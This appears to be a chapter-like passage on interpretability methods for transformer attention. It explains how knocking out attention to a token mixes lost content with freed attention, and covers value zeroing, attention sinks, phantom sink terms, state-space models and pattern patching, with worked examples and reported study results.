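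Khan and colleagues conclude that the description outweighs the name, which would mean that the marker receives information from both and the description contributes more. But the description might also draw attention away from the name. Both explanations predict the recovery they measured. Comparing the attention weights on the name before and after the block would help distinguish them. If those weights barely rose in the heads that affect the answer, redistributed attention in those heads could not account for much of the recovery.

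Blocking attention might also impair the model generally. To test for this, Osaka and colleagues replaced the image's stored keys and values with those from a second image that had a different correct count. When they did this before the model had written down the colours it needed, its answers moved toward the second image's count. A general impairment would not favour that count. However, the replacement changed keys as well as values, so it could also have moved attention.

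### Information that arrives through other tokens

Blocking attention from a query token to a source token cuts only the direct route between them. Tokens in between may already have picked up the source's information by attending to it in earlier layers, and the query can still attend to those tokens.

Abhinandan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B with the question placed either before or after the image. On 250 yes/no items, they blocked attention from the answer position alone, in all 36 layers.

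| Answer position's attention blocked to | Change in accuracy, question before image | Change in accuracy, question after image |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| The image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| A random span of text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

When the question came after the image, blocking attention from the answer position to the question reduced accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. Every other position could still attend to the question. Punctuation and the closing instruction to answer yes or no came after it, so they could take in its content in early layers, and the answer position could then get it from them. The knockout therefore measures what the direct edge adds to these indirect routes, as Abhinandan and colleagues point out, and not the answer's total dependence on the question.

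The zero for the image in the last column has the same limit. The answer may still depend on what the question tokens took from the image, even though it does not need to read the image directly. When the question comes before the image, the image tokens can carry the question's content forward. Abhinandan and colleagues found that the question changed the image tokens' internal states in this arrangement, so the question can affect the answer through them even though blocking its direct edge to the answer changed almost nothing.

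One remedy is to block each step of the route separately. Zhang and colleagues did this in four models that process audio and text, using windows of five layers. They blocked the answer's attention to the audio, the prompt's attention to the audio and the answer's attention to the prompt. In speech recognition, the answer's direct attention to the audio was consistently important. In question answering, blocking it had a weaker effect than blocking either step of the route through the prompt.

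Another remedy is to block the possible relay tokens from attending to the source as well. When Abhinandan and colleagues placed the question first and blocked attention to the image from the whole span after the question, the loss in accuracy grew from 0.096 to 0.204. They treat this wider block only as supporting evidence because it behaved less cleanly.

Relays can also persist through a long reply. Osaka and colleagues gave their model the same 64 tokens of reasoning to continue in two conditions. The question tokens could read the image in the first condition but not in the second. The researchers then blocked the image for the rest of the reply. When the model had originally written the reasoning with the image available to the question, accuracy fell by 6 points in the first condition and 14 in the second. The visible text was identical, so the difference must lie in the stored states,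 although the experiment does not identify which ones.

Relays change where an experimenter should look for redistribution. If a relay collects T's content, C may draw attention away from T at the relay, several layers before any of that content reaches the answer position. A block at the answer position would then come too late to restore T. In the factual queries, for example, the last subject token gathers information about the whole subject, so a competitor might draw attention away there.

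### What a null result can hide

Blocking an edge that the model uses may leave the answer unchanged because of relays or redundant heads. Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of Laya's 448 heads with its average, one head at a time. This changed the rate of following the name by at most 8.8 points, while blocking attention to the name in all heads of four layers lowered the rate by about 50 points. A head's attention to the name did not predict the effect of replacing its output (rank correlation 0.01), so picking the head that attends most to C is a poor way to find the one that most affects the answer.

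A window can also be too narrow or in the wrong place. In Laya, blocking the name in layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points, but only three other layers had effects of at least 5 points when each was blocked on its own. Even with the right window, self-repair may mask the effect.

Osaka and colleagues note that accuracy can also hide changes, since some answers may improve while others get worse, leaving the total the same. A small sample can also miss effects. By the formula they give, if none of 100 independent answers changes, the 95 percent interval for the true rate of change still extends to 3.6 percent. They conclude that zero loss of accuracy does not show that the information is absent or unused.

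T's attention weight helps to interpret a null result for a redistribution claim. If the weight hardly rose, perhaps because a sink took the freed attention, the block never created the condition that the claim describes. If the weight rose a great deal and the logit difference still did not move, the result is stronger evidence against the claim, at least for those heads and that query position.

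### Leaving only the first and current tokens readable

Researchers sometimes want to remove everything a head brings in from other positions. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this by letting each query attend only to the first token and itself. They call the method Attention Sink ablation and acknowledge that it is the same as knocking out attention to all the other tokens. They keep the first token because heads tend to attend to it by default when their specific function isn't needed, and the current token so that its own processing continues. This should keep the model closer to its ordinary states than a harsher ablation would.

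They support this with measurements from six models of around 7 billion parameters. At the last token of their prompts, the first and current tokens together already received 63.9 to 79.5 percent of the attention, averaged over layers and heads.

Zhou and colleagues used the method to study errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". They restricted attention from a chosen layer through the last. With the best starting layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 7.8 to 20.7 percentage points. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 45.2 to 65.9 percent. Late attention layers had therefore been suppressing an answer that earlier layers supported. The reported gains are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they measured the gains.

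They also restricted attention in a sliding window of layers in Llama-3.1-8B. This lowered accuracy on negated prompts when the window was around layer 14 and raised it when the window was around layer 17. In this version, they held the attention patterns in all other layers at their original values, so the measurements exclude any effect the block would have had on where later heads attend.

The average share of attention understates the disturbance in the heads that matter most. A head that gives the first and current tokens 0.05 each and the other 0.90 to content tokens would give the first two 0.5 each once the content tokens are blocked. The effect on the output depends on the value vectors of those two tokens. The first token seems close to neutral. Geva and colleagues converted the combined output of each attention layer in GPT-2 into vocabulary scores and checked whether any layer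 ranked the correct answer first. At least one layer did so for 68.2 percent of queries normally, and none did for any query when the last position could read only the first token.

The current token is less neutral, because its residual stream may already hold information that earlier layers collected. When the last position could read only itself, an attention layer still ranked the answer first for 32.9 percent of the queries. A head restricted to these two tokens therefore cannot bring in anything new, but it can still pass on, and even amplify, what the position has already received.

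The variant blocks both C and T, so it cannot by itself test whether attention is redistributed between them. It can show whether reading other tokens in a given layer helps or hurts the answer. To test whether C was drawing attention away from T, an experimenter then has to unblock T while keeping C blocked.

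## Separating the lost content from the freed attention

A knockout removes the competitor C's content and frees the attention C received at the same time. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs edits that change only one of them.

The edits differ mainly in how they handle C's attention weight. The experimenter must either move it to other tokens or let the total fall below one. Each choice reflects a different assumption about what the head would have done without C, and the measured effect depends on that assumption.

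In the table, v̄ is the weighted mean of the other tokens' values, as before. B is an attention sink, v′ is a value from elsewhere, and a_C′ is C's weight after its score falls.

| Edit | What stays fixed | Change in the head's output | What it isolates | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full block (for comparison) | Other tokens' scores, all values | a_C(v̄ − v_C) | Neither term; it gives their sum | Other tokens receive attention in proportion to what they already had |
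| Value zeroing | All weights, other tokens' values | −a_C v_C | Lost content | The output may shrink, and zero may be an unusual value for C |
| Value replacement | All weights, other tokens' values | a_C(v′ − v_C) | The difference between C's content and the donor's | The result depends on the donor |
| Zeroing C's weight without renormalizing | Other tokens' weights, all values | −a_C v_C | Lost content on chosen edges | The weights sum to less than one, which an ordinary softmax cannot produce |
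| Moving C's weight to a near-null sink | Weights of all tokens except C and B, all values | a_C(v_B − v_C) | Lost content, if v_B is close to zero | Whatever the sink's value does carry grows with its weight |
| Lowering C's score to a neutral token's level | Other tokens' scores, all values | (a_C − a_C′)(v̄ − v_C) | The effect of C's extra attention | The result depends on the neutral token and still includes some lost content |

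The edits to weights and scores take a few lines of code:

```
w = softmax(scores)                         # one query in one head
freed = w[C]

zeroed = copy(w);  zeroed[C] = 0            # sums to 1 - freed
to_sink = copy(zeroed);  to_sink[B] += freed

s = copy(scores);  s[C] = -infinity
blocked = softmax(s)

s = copy(scores);  s[C] = scores[NEUTRAL]
lowered = softmax(s)
```

In the earlier three-token example, the target T has a weight of 0.2, C has 0.7 and B has 0.1. Their unnormalized weights (the exponentials of the scores) are 2, 7 and 1. T adds 4 logits to the answer per unit of weight, and B adds nothing. The next table gives the head's contribution to the answer after each edit, for three possible effects of C.

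| Edit | C's effect is 0 | C's effect is −1 | C's effect is +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Value zeroing, zeroing C's weight, or moving it to B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving C the same unnormalized weight as B | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| Full block | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

When C's effect is 0, neither zeroing its value nor moving its weight to B changes anything. Only the last two edits raise the contribution.

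Value zeroing leaves the head's output at (1 − a_C)v̄, while a full block leaves it at v̄. Both outputs point in the same direction, but the second is longer by a factor of 1/(1 − a_C), which is 3.33 here. Within a single head, freed attention therefore scales the remaining tokens' contributions equally and cannot turn a net contribution toward an answer into one against it. A layer's combined output can still change direction, because its heads usually give C different weights, so the block amplifies their outputs by different factors.

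Within one head, the effects of losing C's content and freeing its attention add up. They may not add up in the final answer, because later layers are nonlinear. An experimenter can check this with four runs: the original, one with C's value zeroed, one with C blocked, and one with C blocked but its original contribution a_C v_C added back to the head's output. The last run frees the attention without losing the content. If C's effect is −1, the head's contributions in the four runs are 0.10, 0.80, 2.67 and 1.97. Freeing the attention adds 1.87 whether C's content is present or absent. If it changes the final logit difference by different amounts in those two cases, later layers are combining the effects nonlinearly.

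### Removing content while keeping the pattern

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced value zeroing to measure how much one token contributes to another's representation. They set a token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, recomputed the layer's output at another position, and measured the cosine distance between the new and original outputs. They left the queries and keys unchanged because removing the token's whole representation would also have changed the attention weights, and they wanted to measure the token's contribution under the model's original attention pattern.

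Value zeroing was tested on BERT, an early transformer that predicts masked words. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" determines that the masked verb is "do" and not "does". Across the layers, value zeroing gave such cue words more credit than the competing measures did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Value zeroing keeps the attention pattern fixed, which makes it suitable for tracing content but prevents it from detecting redistribution of attention.

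Zeroing C's weight after the softmax has the same effect on one head's output at one query as zeroing C's value vector, but it is more selective. Zeroing the value vector removes C's content for every query that attends to C and, in models where several heads share one set of values, for all of those heads. A token between C and the answer may then lose content that the experimenter meant to keep.

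*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an edit of this kind to decide which image tokens a model can discard. Its formula sets the last input token's attention weight on one image token to zero and compares the attention output before and after. The method kept an average of about ten of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-v1.5 7B, an open model that reads images and text. On GQA, a set of questions about images, selecting tokens this way gave 61.3 percent accuracy, against 60.3 percent for keeping the ten tokens that received the most attention from the last input token. On MM-Vet, which requires longer answers, the scores were 31.9 and 25.4.

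This is the expected pattern if some heavily attended image tokens are sinks. Sinks have large attention weights but contribute little content, so they rank low under an edit that isolates lost content. A pure competitor would rank low for the same reason.

### Replacing the value

Later layers may rely on a component that all of a head's values share, and zeroing C's value removes C's contribution to it. Replacing C's value with its value from another input keeps whatever the two values have in common, so it tests whether C's specific content matters.

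*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares blocking attention to tokens with zeroing their values in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. The part of the model studied has 18 layers and plans 50 actions at a time, with one token for each. The first and last action tokens receive extra attention, and earlier work had called them sinks. The researchers edited these two tokens in all layers and ran 250 episodes in a simulated kitchen for each edit. The success rate was 3.2 percentage points higher with the tokens blocked and 2.8 points higher with their values zeroed, both within the range of chance.

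Value replacement swapped in the value of the same token from another scene, rescaled to the original length so that only its direction changed. Replacing both end tokens' values lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on which of three scenes supplied them. The same edit to two interior tokens lowered it by 25.2 or 28.4 points, depending on the pair. The interior tokens' content evidently matters more, although the comparison is slightly uneven. The robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again, so it executes both interior tokens but only one end token.

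The size of the disturbance also depended on the donor scene. Replacing the end tokens' values changed the executed actions by an average of 0.0027 with one donor and by 0.0156 and 0.0171 with the other two. A test that uses only one donor can therefore make the same token look almost irrelevant or fairly important.

Setting the replacement value v′ to v̄ reproduces a knockout exactly. The head's output becomes a_C v̄ + (1 − a_C)v̄ = v̄, even though the attention pattern has not changed. In the example, giving C a value with an effect of 2.67 raises the head's contribution to 2.67, just as blocking C does. A replacement value taken from other tokens in the same text can therefore bring the freed-attention term back into the measurement. Values taken from other inputs reduce this risk, but they can still resemble v̄ if the head's values vary little.

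### Where the freed attention goes

In language models, the token that gains the most attention from a full block is often a sink. Suppose T, C and the sink B have unnormalized weights of 2, 2 and 16. B then has 80 percent of the attention and receives 89 percent of what is freed by blocking C. T's weight rises only from 0.100 to 0.111, and the head's contribution to the answer rises only from 0.40 to 0.44.

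Blocking attention to C in such a head has nearly the same effect as zeroing C's value. If C's effect were −1, zeroing its value would raise the contribution from 0.30 to 0.40, and blocking it would raise it to 0.44, so most of the block's effect would come from losing C's content. If the experimenter blocked the sink along with C, T would receive all the attention and contribute 4 logits, but nearly all of that rise would come from removing the sink.

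Fan and colleagues report one example in which they removed the sink tokens among LLaVA's image tokens from the input. These tokens had held 0.0534 of the attention, and the sinks in the text prompt gained 0.0505, or about 95 percent of that amount. Removing tokens from the input can also change the other tokens' scores, so the figure may not reflect renormalization alone. But the example shows that freed attention can go mostly to other sinks, with little reaching ordinary tokens.

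Moving C's weight to a chosen token prevents the softmax from redistributing it across the remaining tokens. Fan and colleagues tested two edits to the attention that text tokens gave to the image. In one, they blocked all of it. In the other, which they call attention merging, they blocked 575 of the 576 image tokens and gave their combined weight to the remaining one, so the weights on text tokens in an edited layer were the same as before the edit.

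| Layers edited | GQA accuracy, attention to image blocked | GQA accuracy, attention merged onto one image token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.95 | 61.95 |
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 9–15 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

Blocking the image in the first two layers lowered the score by 4.5 points, and merging recovered all of them. Three other choices of the remaining token gave scores of 61.55 to 61.83. One image token cannot carry the content of the other 575, so the loss from blocking must have come mainly from the attention that moved to text tokens. In layers 9 to 15, merging was worse than blocking, which indicates that performance depended on the image's content there. A researcher with only the knockout results would have concluded that the model uses the image's content in both sets of layers.

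The disturbance was largely confined to the first layer. Blocking the image there lowered the average score across four benchmarks and two model sizes from 72.6 to 65.2, while blocking it in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the value vectors, which differ greatly between image and text tokens in the first layer. Text tokens can receive the unneeded attention in place of the image only once their value vectors are suitable.

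Moving C's weight to a null sink is a control for a redistribution claim. If blocking C restores the answer but moving its weight to the sink doesn't, the effect depends on other tokens receiving the attention. To test whether T must be one of them, the experimenter can block C again while holding T's weight at its original value, so that only the other tokens gain. If the answer still recovers, the recovery doesn't require T to gain attention.

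### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

A sink is a suitable place for C's attention weight only if attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that sinks with similar attention patterns can differ in how much they add. Some have values close to zero, so a head can attend to them when it has nothing useful to add. Others have values of ordinary size and send the same content to many positions, which the paper calls broadcasting.

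A single head was first trained on an artificial task with 32 tokens. At some positions the head had to add nothing to the residual stream, and at others it had to cancel the token already there. The first token was set aside for the head to use as a sink. The head learned to give the sink 99.29 percent of its attention where it had to add nothing and 1.22 percent where it had to cancel a token. After multiplication by the output matrix, the sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

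| Edit to the sink | Mean squared error on the task | Change in output where the head should add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 | 0 |
| Value zeroed | 0.0187 | 0.008 |
| Value replaced with the sink's value from another input | 0.0187 | 0 |
| Attention removed and the rest renormalized | 0.144 | 0.500 |
| Value replaced with an ordinary token's | 0.500 | 0.979 |

The sink contributed no content, so the rise in error from 0.0187 to 0.144 after the block came from freed attention. For a query with 99.29 percent of its attention on the sink, renormalization multiplies every other weight by about 141. The head then adds an average of ordinary values when it should add nothing. Inserting one ordinary value does more damage than the block, probably because the values of many random tokens partly cancel out when averaged.

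The results were different for a broadcast sink. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to copy a transformed version of one selected token to every position. In the second layer, zeroing the selected token's value raised the error from 0.048 to 3.07, and removing attention to that token raised it to 2.27. Zeroing an ordinary token's value barely changed the error. When they replaced the selected token's value with the one from another input, the output moved toward the correct result for that input, so the sink's value carried the content the model was copying.

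They then repeated the edits in pretrained vision transformers. For null sinks, zeroing the value or replacing it with a sink value from another image had little effect on the final representations of the image patches. Removing attention to the sink or inserting an ordinary value was much more disruptive. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value and removing the attention were both disruptive, while a sink value from another image did much less damage than an ordinary value. The content that broadcast sinks share in these models therefore seems to be largely the same for every image.

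Fesser and colleagues class a sink as null if its value vector is at most a fifth as long as the other tokens' average, and as broadcast if it is at least half as long. The same measurement is a reasonable first check on the sink that will receive C's weight, although the thresholds come from vision models. The experimenter should also check the sink's effect on the answer directly. If B's effect in the three-token example were −0.5 instead of 0, moving C's weight to B would lower the head's contribution by 0.35 logits, which could look like a loss of content from C.

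A null sink also meets the definition of suppression by redistribution in every head that uses it, because it holds attention that other tokens would otherwise receive. Blocking the sink may strengthen T simply because the head can no longer put attention where it adds little to the output. That is a real effect of the sink, but it is different from a distracting word taking T's place, and blocking alone does not distinguish the two.

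### A small value can still matter

The robot model also has a sink, a marker token at the start of the input. In layer 1 this token receives 78 percent of the attention, and its value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. This short length makes it look like a null sink. Zheng and colleagues applied three edits to the token in all layers, then measured how much the planned actions changed from 15 starting states and how often the robot succeeded in 250 episodes.

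| Edit to the first token | Median change in planned actions | Successful episodes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Attention blocked | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value zeroed | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value taken from another observation | 0.003 | 107 |

Zeroing the token's value changed the actions far more than blocking the token did, the reverse of what Fesser and colleagues found for null sinks. Replacing it with the value from another observation barely changed the actions. The policy apparently relies on this value as a constant that is much the same in every scene, so zeroing it does more than remove information about the scene. Replacing the value therefore gives a better estimate of how much the token's specific content matters here.

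Zheng and colleagues also measured the immediate change in each attention layer's output, with the layer's queries, keys and values held fixed. Blocking the token changed the output by 5.67 on average, and zeroing the token's value changed it by 2.96, a ratio of 1.91. The freed attention increased the local disturbance rather than making up for the missing value, even though blocking changed the final actions less than zeroing did.

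The local averages leave out queries with more than 99.99 percent of their attention on the first token, because dividing by the tiny remainder is numerically unstable. This excluded 2.8 percent of queries overall but about half of those in layer 1, where the sink is strongest. The final actions also depend on the later layers and on ten rounds of refinement, which may respond more to the direction of a disturbance than to its size. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their measurements show that the size of a local change cannot be used to decide which edit disturbs the whole model less.

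An edit can also change behaviour without damaging it. Value zeroing raised the share of successful episodes by 13.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 7.0 to 19.4. In a second run the gain was 6.0 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 11.8. The mechanism behind the gain is unknown, so the success count alone doesn't show that the edit removed something harmful.

### Deleting with and without renormalizing

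For ordinary tokens, leaving the weights unnormalized can do more harm than renormalizing them. Mudarisov and colleagues write the error of each edit in terms of the tokens that the head keeps and those it drops. Let M be the total weight of the kept tokens, and let μ_kept and μ_dropped be the weighted mean values of the two groups. The head's original output minus its edited output is then

without renormalizing: (1 − M) μ_dropped

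with renormalizing: (1 − M)(μ_dropped − μ_kept).

If all tokens have the same value, dropping 40 percent of the attention without renormalizing shrinks the output by 40 percent, even though the dropped tokens held no distinct information. Renormalizing restores the output exactly. If the dropped tokens have values of zero, dropping them without renormalizing leaves the output unchanged, and renormalizing introduces an error, as with C in the three-token example. Renormalizing gives the smaller error when μ_dropped is closer to μ_kept than to zero.

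Mudarisov and colleagues measured how much this matters in whole models. At every query, head and layer, they kept only the N tokens with the highest weights, without renormalizing those weights, and found the smallest N that kept the average loss within 5 percent of normal. On web text with 1,024-token contexts, N ranged from 12 in Gemma-2-9B to 226 in Gemma-7B. Renormalizing the kept weights could reduce N substantially, by an amount that varied with the model and the tolerance. So some of the tokens that seemed necessary under plain deletion were needed to maintain the size of the output, not for any distinct content.

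The same problem can affect a test of C's content. If zeroing C's weight without renormalizing changes the answer, C may have supplied something specific, or the head's output may have become too small. Replacing C's value with one from another input helps to separate these explanations, because it restores roughly the usual size without restoring C's content. If the answer then returns to normal, the loss of C's specific content did not cause the change.

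### Lowering the score to a neutral level

A claim of distraction usually means that C received more attention than an unremarkable token would have. A full block goes beyond this, because even an unremarkable token takes some attention. Lowering C's score to a neutral token's level matches the claim more closely. In the example, this reduces C's unnormalized weight from 7 to 1, so T's weight becomes 2/4 and the head's contribution rises from 0.80 to 2.00. The full block adds another 0.67 because it also removes C's ordinary share.

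This edit still removes some of C's content, because it lowers C's attention weight from 0.70 to 0.25. To isolate the effect of the freed attention, the experimenter can zero C's value in both the original and edited runs. The change in the head's output is then (a_C − a_C′)v̄, which contributes 1.20 logits in the example, regardless of C's own effect.

The neutral token should not be a sink with a high score. B had a low score in the first example, but in the head with unnormalized weights of 2, 2 and 16, B has the weight of 16. Giving C that weight too would increase C's share of the attention from 10 to 47 percent and reduce T's contribution from 0.40 to 0.24. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that C had been helping T. An ordinary token of the same kind as C is a better reference, and a median over several such tokens is less sensitive to the choice of any one.

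Position also affects the scores, because many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. In the robot model's first layer, the two end tokens received 7.2 percent of the attention within the action sequence at the earliest stage of refinement. When Zheng and colleagues removed the rotation and left the tokens' content unchanged, the figure fell to 4.0 percent, exactly an even share. A reference token from a different position could therefore make C's score look unusually high because of position rather than content. Taking C's score from a matched prompt avoids some of these problems, but the rest of the attention pattern may also differ between the prompts, which leads to patching.

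### Models with a built-in sink term

Some models let a head abstain without using a real token as a sink. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, describes the method in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Each head has a learned number b, and the softmax becomes

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k)).

The extra term acts as a key that belongs to no token and has a value vector of zero. The weights on the real tokens now sum to less than one, and the remaining weight adds nothing to the output.

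Blocking C still multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − a_C), but the phantom key receives part of the freed attention. Suppose the three-token head also has a phantom key with an unnormalized weight of 10. T then has a weight of 2/20 and contributes 0.40 logits. After the block, T has a weight of 2/13 and contributes 0.62 logits. The phantom key receives 77 percent of the freed attention, and T gains 0.22 logits instead of 1.87. The sink term reduces the confound but does not eliminate it. An experimenter who rescaled the real tokens' weights to sum to one after the block would restore the full confound and report a contribution of 2.67 logits.

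Zeroing C's weight without renormalizing is also a cleaner control in these models, because it is the same as moving that weight to the phantom key, whose value is exactly zero. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than one, which is normal for such a head. Blocking every token is also safe, because the denominator still contains exp(b) and the head outputs zero.

Wang compared the phantom key with a learned sink token, an extra token whose key and value are both learned, and pointed out that, unlike the phantom key, this token still adds its value to the output when it absorbs attention. Moving C's weight to a learned sink token therefore requires the same checks as moving it to an ordinary sink.

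Other models use a gate, a learned factor that can shrink a head's output. The softmax inside a gated head still renormalizes after a block, and a gate computed from the query position's own input scales the lost content and the freed attention by the same factor. But gating can change which kinds of sinks form. In vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, gating reduced null sinks from 0.25 per image to none and increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. They trained only one model of each type, so the exact numbers may not generalize. Still, moving C's weight to the most attended token of a gated model might amplify shared content instead of discarding the weight.

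### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have no softmax over tokens, so removing one token's contribution does not free any attention. Each layer carries a state forward through the text and updates it at every token. In simplified form,

h_t = f_t h_{t−1} + w_t,

where h_t is the state after token t, w_t is what the token writes, and f_t is the fraction of the old state that survives. If T comes before C, T's contribution to a later state includes the factor f_C. Setting C's write to zero removes C's content and leaves every other token's contribution unchanged, as long as the other factors in that layer stay fixed.

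C can still weaken T by making the layer forget what T wrote. Suppose T has written 4 into the state and f_C is 0.25. Only 1 of that remains after C. Zeroing C's write doesn't change this, but setting f_C to 1 restores the full 4. This suppression depends on order, because C can erase only what came before it. In an attention head, by contrast, C can draw attention from T whether it comes before or after T, provided the query can read both.

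In Mamba, one input-dependent quantity controls both how much of the old state survives and how strongly the new token writes to it. Skipping C altogether therefore removes both the content it writes and the forgetting it causes, much as a knockout combines lost content with freed attention. Separating them requires editing f_C and w_C independently. The experimenter must also choose a counterfactual again. Setting f_C to 1 assumes that the layer would otherwise have forgotten nothing at that point, but a neutral token in C's place might also have erased part of T's content.

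## Patching attention patterns while holding values fixed

To lower C's score to a neutral level, the experimenter has to choose that level. A matched prompt in which C does not compete avoids this choice, because the model's own attention pattern on that prompt serves as the baseline. Pattern patching applies the attention pattern from one run to the value vectors from the other. If C weakens the target by drawing attention away from it, changing the pattern should account for much of that weakening even when all the values stay the same.

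### Four combinations of pattern and values

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write two prompts with the same number of tokens that differ only in whether C competes, for example by replacing C with a neutral word of the same token length.
2. Run both prompts. In the chosen heads, record the attention pattern at the query position and every value vector. The run with C inactive is the baseline run, and the other is the competitor run.
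3. Run the competitor prompt again with each of the four combinations of pattern and values, computing the chosen heads' outputs from the recorded numbers.
4. Compare the four logit differences.

```
base = record(model, prompt_without_C)
comp = record(model, prompt_with_C)

def combine(pattern_run, value_run):
    outputs = {h: pattern_run.pattern[h][QUERY] @ value_run.values[h]
               for h in HEADS}
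    return run(model, prompt_with_C, replace_at_query=outputs).logit_diff

for p in (base, comp):
    for v in (base, comp):
        print(combine(p, v))
```

Combining the competitor run's own attention pattern and values must reproduce that run, so we can use this combination to test the code. The baseline pattern and baseline values together might not reproduce the baseline answer, because the rest of the model still processes the competitor prompt.

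Suppose that T, C and B have weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the baseline run, and that their effects on the answer per unit of weight are 4, 0 and 0. In the competitor run the weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the effects are 3, −1 and 0. The head then contributes the following to the answer's logit:

| | Baseline values | Competitor-run values |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pattern | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Competitor-run pattern | 0.8 | −0.1 |

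The contribution falls by 2.5 in total. Changing only the pattern lowers it by 1.6, and changing only the values lowers it by 0.7. The remaining 0.2 is an interaction, which appears only when both change.

Write p and p′ for a token's weight in the baseline and competitor runs, and c and c′ for its effect. The whole change is then

Σ p′c′ − Σ pc = Σ (p′ − p)c + Σ p(c′ − c) + Σ (p′ − p)(c′ − c).

*Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) derives this split for a head whose keys and values both change. In the example, the interaction combines two opposing parts. T contributes +0.4 because its value has become less favourable but the head now attends to T less than in the baseline pattern, which weakens the effect of that change. C contributes −0.6 because its value has become harmful and the head attends to it more.

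This split does not depend on which value counts as zero, unlike the division into lost content and freed attention. Adding the same constant to every effect in both runs leaves all three terms unchanged, because the changes in attention weight sum to zero.

The shares depend on which run is patched. In the baseline run, patching in the competitor run's pattern alone produces 64 percent of the fall, and patching in its values alone produces 28 percent. In the competitor run, restoring the baseline pattern recovers 1.8 logits (72 percent), and restoring the baseline values recovers 0.9 (36 percent). The first two shares add up to 92 percent and the second two to 108 percent, so a study should report all four results or at least name the run it patched into.

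Huang and colleagues measured how much the interaction between keys and values matters in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each of six combinations of model, task and layer, they took 32 pairs of prompts and replaced the keys, the values or both for each of eight spans of text. They predicted the resulting change in the answer's margin and then ran the model to measure it. Predictions that only added the effects of keys and values had errors more than nine times as large as predictions that included the interaction. For a retrieval task at layer 21 of the larger model, the average error was 0.108 without the interaction and 0.008 with it.

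The interaction calculated inside the edited layer also correlated at 0.997 or more with the interaction measured in the final answers. For single-layer edits in these models, the head's algebra therefore predicts the downstream effect well. The interaction is a product of two changes, so it shrinks roughly with the square of the edit's size, and a gradient-based estimate omits it.

### A stronger competitor or a demoted target

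A large pattern effect shows that the target lost influence because attention moved, but not why it moved. C's score may have risen, or T's score may have fallen because the new prompt made T a poorer match for the query.

The ratio of T's weight to B's separates these explanations, because the softmax's shared denominator cancels:

a_T / a_B = exp(s_T − s_B).

C's score does not appear in this expression, so a rise in that score alone leaves the ratio unchanged.

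| | T | C | B | Ratio of T to B | Contribution with baseline values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline run | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| C's score rose | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| T's score fell | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 |

Pattern patching gives a fall of 1.6 in both of the last two rows, and only the ratio distinguishes them. C's weight also doubles in the last row although its score has not changed, so a rise in the competitor's weight is poor evidence that the competitor became stronger.

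The test relies on B's score staying the same. To check this, the experimenter can compare T with several other tokens. If T's ratio to B has changed but its ratios to the other tokens have not, B's score is the one that changed.

The ratios also have to be computed separately for each head. Suppose one head has the weights in the first two rows of the table, and another gives T 0.1 and B 0.9 in both runs. The ratio of T to B doesn't change between runs in either head. But if the two heads' patterns are averaged first, the ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.30, which looks like a demotion of the target.

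### Patching scores, keys and queries

Often the scores of both T and C change. In the example, the baseline weights before normalization are 6 for T, 1 for C and 3 for B. If T falls to 3 and C rises to 9, the normalized weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The ratio of T to B is then 1, which is between its values in the two cases where only one score changes. Restoring only C's baseline score raises T's normalized weight to 0.43, restoring only T's raises it to 0.33, and restoring both returns it to 0.6. In this head, the rise in C's score reduced attention to T more than the fall in T's own score did.

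Pasting a raw score from another run carries a small risk. Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax, so two runs can differ by an offset that affects neither pattern. If such an offset raised every score in the competitor run by 1, pasting in C's baseline score would push C down too far. If C's rise were the only real change, T's weight would come out at 0.64 instead of 0.60. Pasting the difference between C's score and B's avoids the problem.

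An attention score depends on a query and a key, and the experimenter can replace either. Replacing C's key changes only C's score, so the ratio of T's attention weight to B's stays the same. Replacing the query can change every score. If C attracts attention through its own features, the effect should depend on C's key, whereas if the prompt directs the model toward C, the effect should depend on the query.

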